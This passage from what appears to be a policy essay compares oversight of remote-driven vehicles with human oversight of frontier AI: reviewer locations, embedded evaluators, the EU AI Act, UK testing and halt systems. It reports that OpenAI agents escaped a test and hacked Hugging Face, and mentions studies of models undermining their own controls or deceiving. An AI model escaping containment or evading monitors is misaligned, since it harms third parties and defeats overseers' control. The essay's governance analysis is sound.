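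These arguments are weaker if nobody can tell where the driver is. A police officer looking at a car cannot see whether its driver is in Leeds or Minsk, and a company that broke the rule would have a reason to hide it. Because foreign drivers would be hard to prosecute, the Commission proposed letting police stop and seize a car that they reasonably believed someone was driving from abroad. A location rule therefore also depends on company records and on property the authorities can seize, much as a licence does.

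The case for keeping the rule is strongest for remote drivers. They can commit serious crimes in seconds, investigators may need to test their blood for evidence, and the delay from distance directly affects their driving. Remote assistants rarely face criminal charges for a mistake, and most of what investigators need from them is in the logs. A country could reasonably require remote drivers to work within its borders until it has an agreement with the host country, and let assistants work abroad for a licensed company that accepts inspections and keeps people nearby who can stop its cars.

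## What does this mean for human oversight of frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The outsiders who see the most of how American developers train and use these models work inside the companies by invitation, and governments outside the United States see much less. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, declined to give a British parliamentary committee the full version of an evaluator's report about its research. The EU is better placed because, since August 2026, it can demand information from foreign developers, fine them and order their models off the European market. Neither Britain nor the EU can halt a model worldwide.

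### Five places and the states that can reach them

Suppose a travel company in Lisbon uses an American developer's model as an agent that can change bookings by itself. A data centre in Sweden processes the agent's requests. If software flags a request as possible misuse, a reviewer in Ireland checks it. An outside evaluator studies the model at the developer's office in San Francisco. One night the agent cancels the bookings of several hundred customers in Brazil.

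| Place | State with direct access | What it could inspect | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, San Francisco | United States | Staff, training records and internal tools | Training, release and any copy the developer controls |
| Data centre, Sweden | Sweden | Equipment and records stored there | Computing at that site |
| Reviewer, Ireland | Ireland | The reviewer's training, workload and decisions | The review work, but not the model |
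| Evaluator, San Francisco | United States | The evaluator's notes and findings | The evaluation, but not the model |
| User, Lisbon | Portugal and the EU | The company's records and contracts | Sale and use of the model in the EU |

The table is an inference from the usual rule that officials need consent to act abroad. Each state would also need a domestic law authorising the action. Brazil is not in the table because the people and machines involved are all elsewhere, though it could apply its law to the cancellations since their effects were felt there.

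Closing a remote driving centre would force the cars to stop, but closing the review office in Ireland would leave the model running with less supervision.

The developer's home state has the most power over users in other countries. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A user's state can act only on its own market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks but kept it available in other countries.

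### Where the human reviewers sit

The clearest published commitment on reviewers' location is in the terms for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models among others. Software checks customers' prompts and the models' answers for signs of abuse and may select a sample for further review, first by other AI models and then by people if necessary. According to Microsoft, the human reviewers confirm or correct the software's classification. They are Microsoft employees, and a manager must approve their access to the data.

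For models deployed in the European Economic Area, Microsoft promises that these employees are located there too. It doesn't give a reason, but the EU's rules on data transfers are a likely one.

The promise covers less than it seems to. Under a "Global" deployment, a data centre in any country where the model is available may process a customer's prompts, although stored copies stay in the region the customer picked. A reviewer in Dublin could therefore be checking an answer produced in Asia. Microsoft also lets approved customers opt out of human review, leaving only software to check for abuse. The terms do not specify the reviewers' languages, which would matter more than their location to a customer writing in Portuguese.

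Microsoft makes no similar promise for the rest of the world. A customer posted a question on Microsoft's support site, *Abuse Monitoring human review location*, asking where the reviewers were. OpenAI's European terms mention "automated systems and human review", but the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, does not give a location.

### Evaluators inside the developers

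Reviewers of flagged use see what customers do with a released model, but not what happens during training or when the developer's own staff use a model before release. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models for a living, so it has an interest in more access, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

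Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

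OpenAI announced its own scheme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls it a pilot. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

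This is narrower than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was also "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the scheme does not meet Altman's pledge.

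Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access but much weaker on authority, because a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave. Gyges (2026) made this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the terms came out, and added that METR was too small and had close social ties to the companies' employees. Anthropic has answered part of the concern about independence by giving up its veto over METR's reports, but it could still withdraw any power it has given METR.

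Funding is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, not just access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Microsoft's digital escorts are an example of access without expertise.

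### The White House accord and OpenAI's halt system

The US government's main arrangement with the developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed in September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that six of them would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

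The president's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's four assessors plausibly satisfy the accord. If they do, the accord's demands are fairly modest.

A developer can stop its own model much faster than any regulator could. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That does not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. Stopping one job is also different from withdrawing a model from all its customers. To use the system, a government would presumably have to ask or order OpenAI to act, and a government outside the United States might find an order hard to enforce.

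### What Britain has been able to obtain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has tested leading developers' models before release for several years, with the developers taking part voluntarily. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, with a model called Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

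Later that month it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. One of the officials told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" (quoted in Stan, 2026). *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration dropped the request in October and that Britain's AI minister said the testing would continue. Britain got its access back, but the episode showed that it could lose that access again without anyone breaking British law.

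The dispute over METR's report is a better test of what information a foreign legislature can get. METR used Anthropic's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The published version is redacted, and Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the redacted material.

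White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the redacted material, writing in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

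Byrne has the stronger argument. The risk of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to keep it confidential, although committees do sometimes leak. If Anthropic refuses again, the committee could summon White, but White works for the company's British and Irish operation and may not have the full report, which is presumably in California.

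British politicians are also unsure what companies have to tell them. After the Hugging Face attack, the chair of another committee asked the AI minister, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. An MP separately asked whether ministers had discussed with the United States the proposals to let the American government temporarily halt AI development. In its answer of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office mentioned regular contacts and a G7 meeting but did not say whether the proposals had come up.

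### How the EU reaches foreign developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and "loss of human control", as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports. These duties are separate from the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems in articles 14 and 26, and none of them requires a human overseer in Europe.

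Article 54 of the Act requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a model on the market. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. The representative keeps the model's technical documents, answers the AI Office's questions and must resign if it believes the developer is breaking the Act. It does more than a taxi company's designated agent, who might only forward court papers, but it still cannot stop the model.

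The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the powers, which are all in force in December 2026:

- Article 91: demand documents and other information from the developer.
- Article 92: evaluate a model and require access to it.
- Article 93: order corrective measures, which can include taking the model off the market.
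- Article 101: impose fines.

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but the strongest current models were released after the 2025 date.

The AI Office has begun with article 91, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It could probably ask Anthropic for the unredacted METR report too, if it needed the report to judge whether the company was managing the risks of its models. This is an inference from the wording of article 91, which a court might read more narrowly. Refusing the AI Office would be a harder decision for Anthropic than refusing Byrne, because the AI Office can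 fine it.

Capacity limits what the AI Office can oversee. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The AI Office can partly compensate by requiring developers to evaluate their own models and checking the results, but someone still has to be able to spot a bad evaluation.

It is also unclear how early the EU can step in. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's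 blog post. The enforcement powers had not yet taken effect. Even now, OpenAI could argue that the Act does not cover an incident during internal testing in California, although the attack affected a company with an office in Paris.

### American proposals and the chip rule

Proposals in the US Congress would replace some of the invitations with legal duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three of them, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

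| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Would place government evaluators inside AI companies |
| MONITOR Act | Would require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Would set no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act would create the closest equivalent to real bank examiners, since a developer could not dismiss a government evaluator. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the American government blocked a dangerous model, people in Lisbon and Nairobi would be safer too. But the evaluators would work for that government, and its allies would learn only what it decided to share. The September request about British testing suggests that it might not always share quickly.

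The United States has also used its control over hardware to reach data centres abroad. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet, without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). One of the developers, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

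Like American regulators' inspections of foreign factories, the chip rule depends on the United States controlling something the foreign business needs. Very few other countries could copy it, because few have comparable control over the supply of advanced chips. The rule can make it harder for a Chinese developer to train or run a model, but it does not require a human to supervise the model, and American inspectors would still need the host country's consent to visit the data centre.

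### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

The arguments about latency that matter for remote drivers hardly apply to frontier models, because a human reviewer may spend a minute on a flagged conversation, long after the model has answered.

Scale is a much bigger problem. Waymo has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty, and each car is in one place. Suppose a model handles 100 million requests a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each. Checking everything would take more than 200,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. If software flags one request in 10,000, about 21 reviewers are enough, but they never see what the software misses. Moving them from Dublin to Manila, or back, would not change that. (The numbers are invented for illustration, and developers rarely publish real ones.)

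Stopping AI agents also differs from stopping a driverless taxi. A taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour covers about 470 metres in 35 seconds, and its sensors keep scanning for pedestrians throughout. If 10,000 copies of an agent each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions in that time. Some of those actions, such as sending a message or publishing a password, would be impossible to undo.

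A driverless taxi has a minimal risk condition, such as stopping at the roadside, because a parked car is usually safe. An AI agent may have no equivalent. If it stops halfway through moving a hospital's records, it could leave the hospital without a usable copy. A developer could design agents to finish or reverse the current step before stopping, but that takes longer, and an agent that has gone wrong may not be trustworthy enough to do it.

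The most serious difference is that a regulator's control over its local market protects people much less well from frontier models than from driverless taxis. When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, nobody on those freeways could be hit by one. If the EU took a model off its market, people elsewhere could still use it to attack a European company, or the model could do so itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face from inside a test. And if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, even the developer's home state cannot recall every copy.

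Some features of the rules for vehicles and aircraft do carry over. One is to hold the company responsible, since a reviewer who sees one conversation in 10,000 has even less control over the outcome than a remote assistant. Another is advance disclosure. In aviation, a country learns the location of the pilot station before it authorises a flight. A government could similarly require developers to disclose, before release, where their reviewers work, which languages they read, who can order a halt and how long it takes. It would not need a treaty to do this, and refusing developers access to its market might be enough to make them comply.
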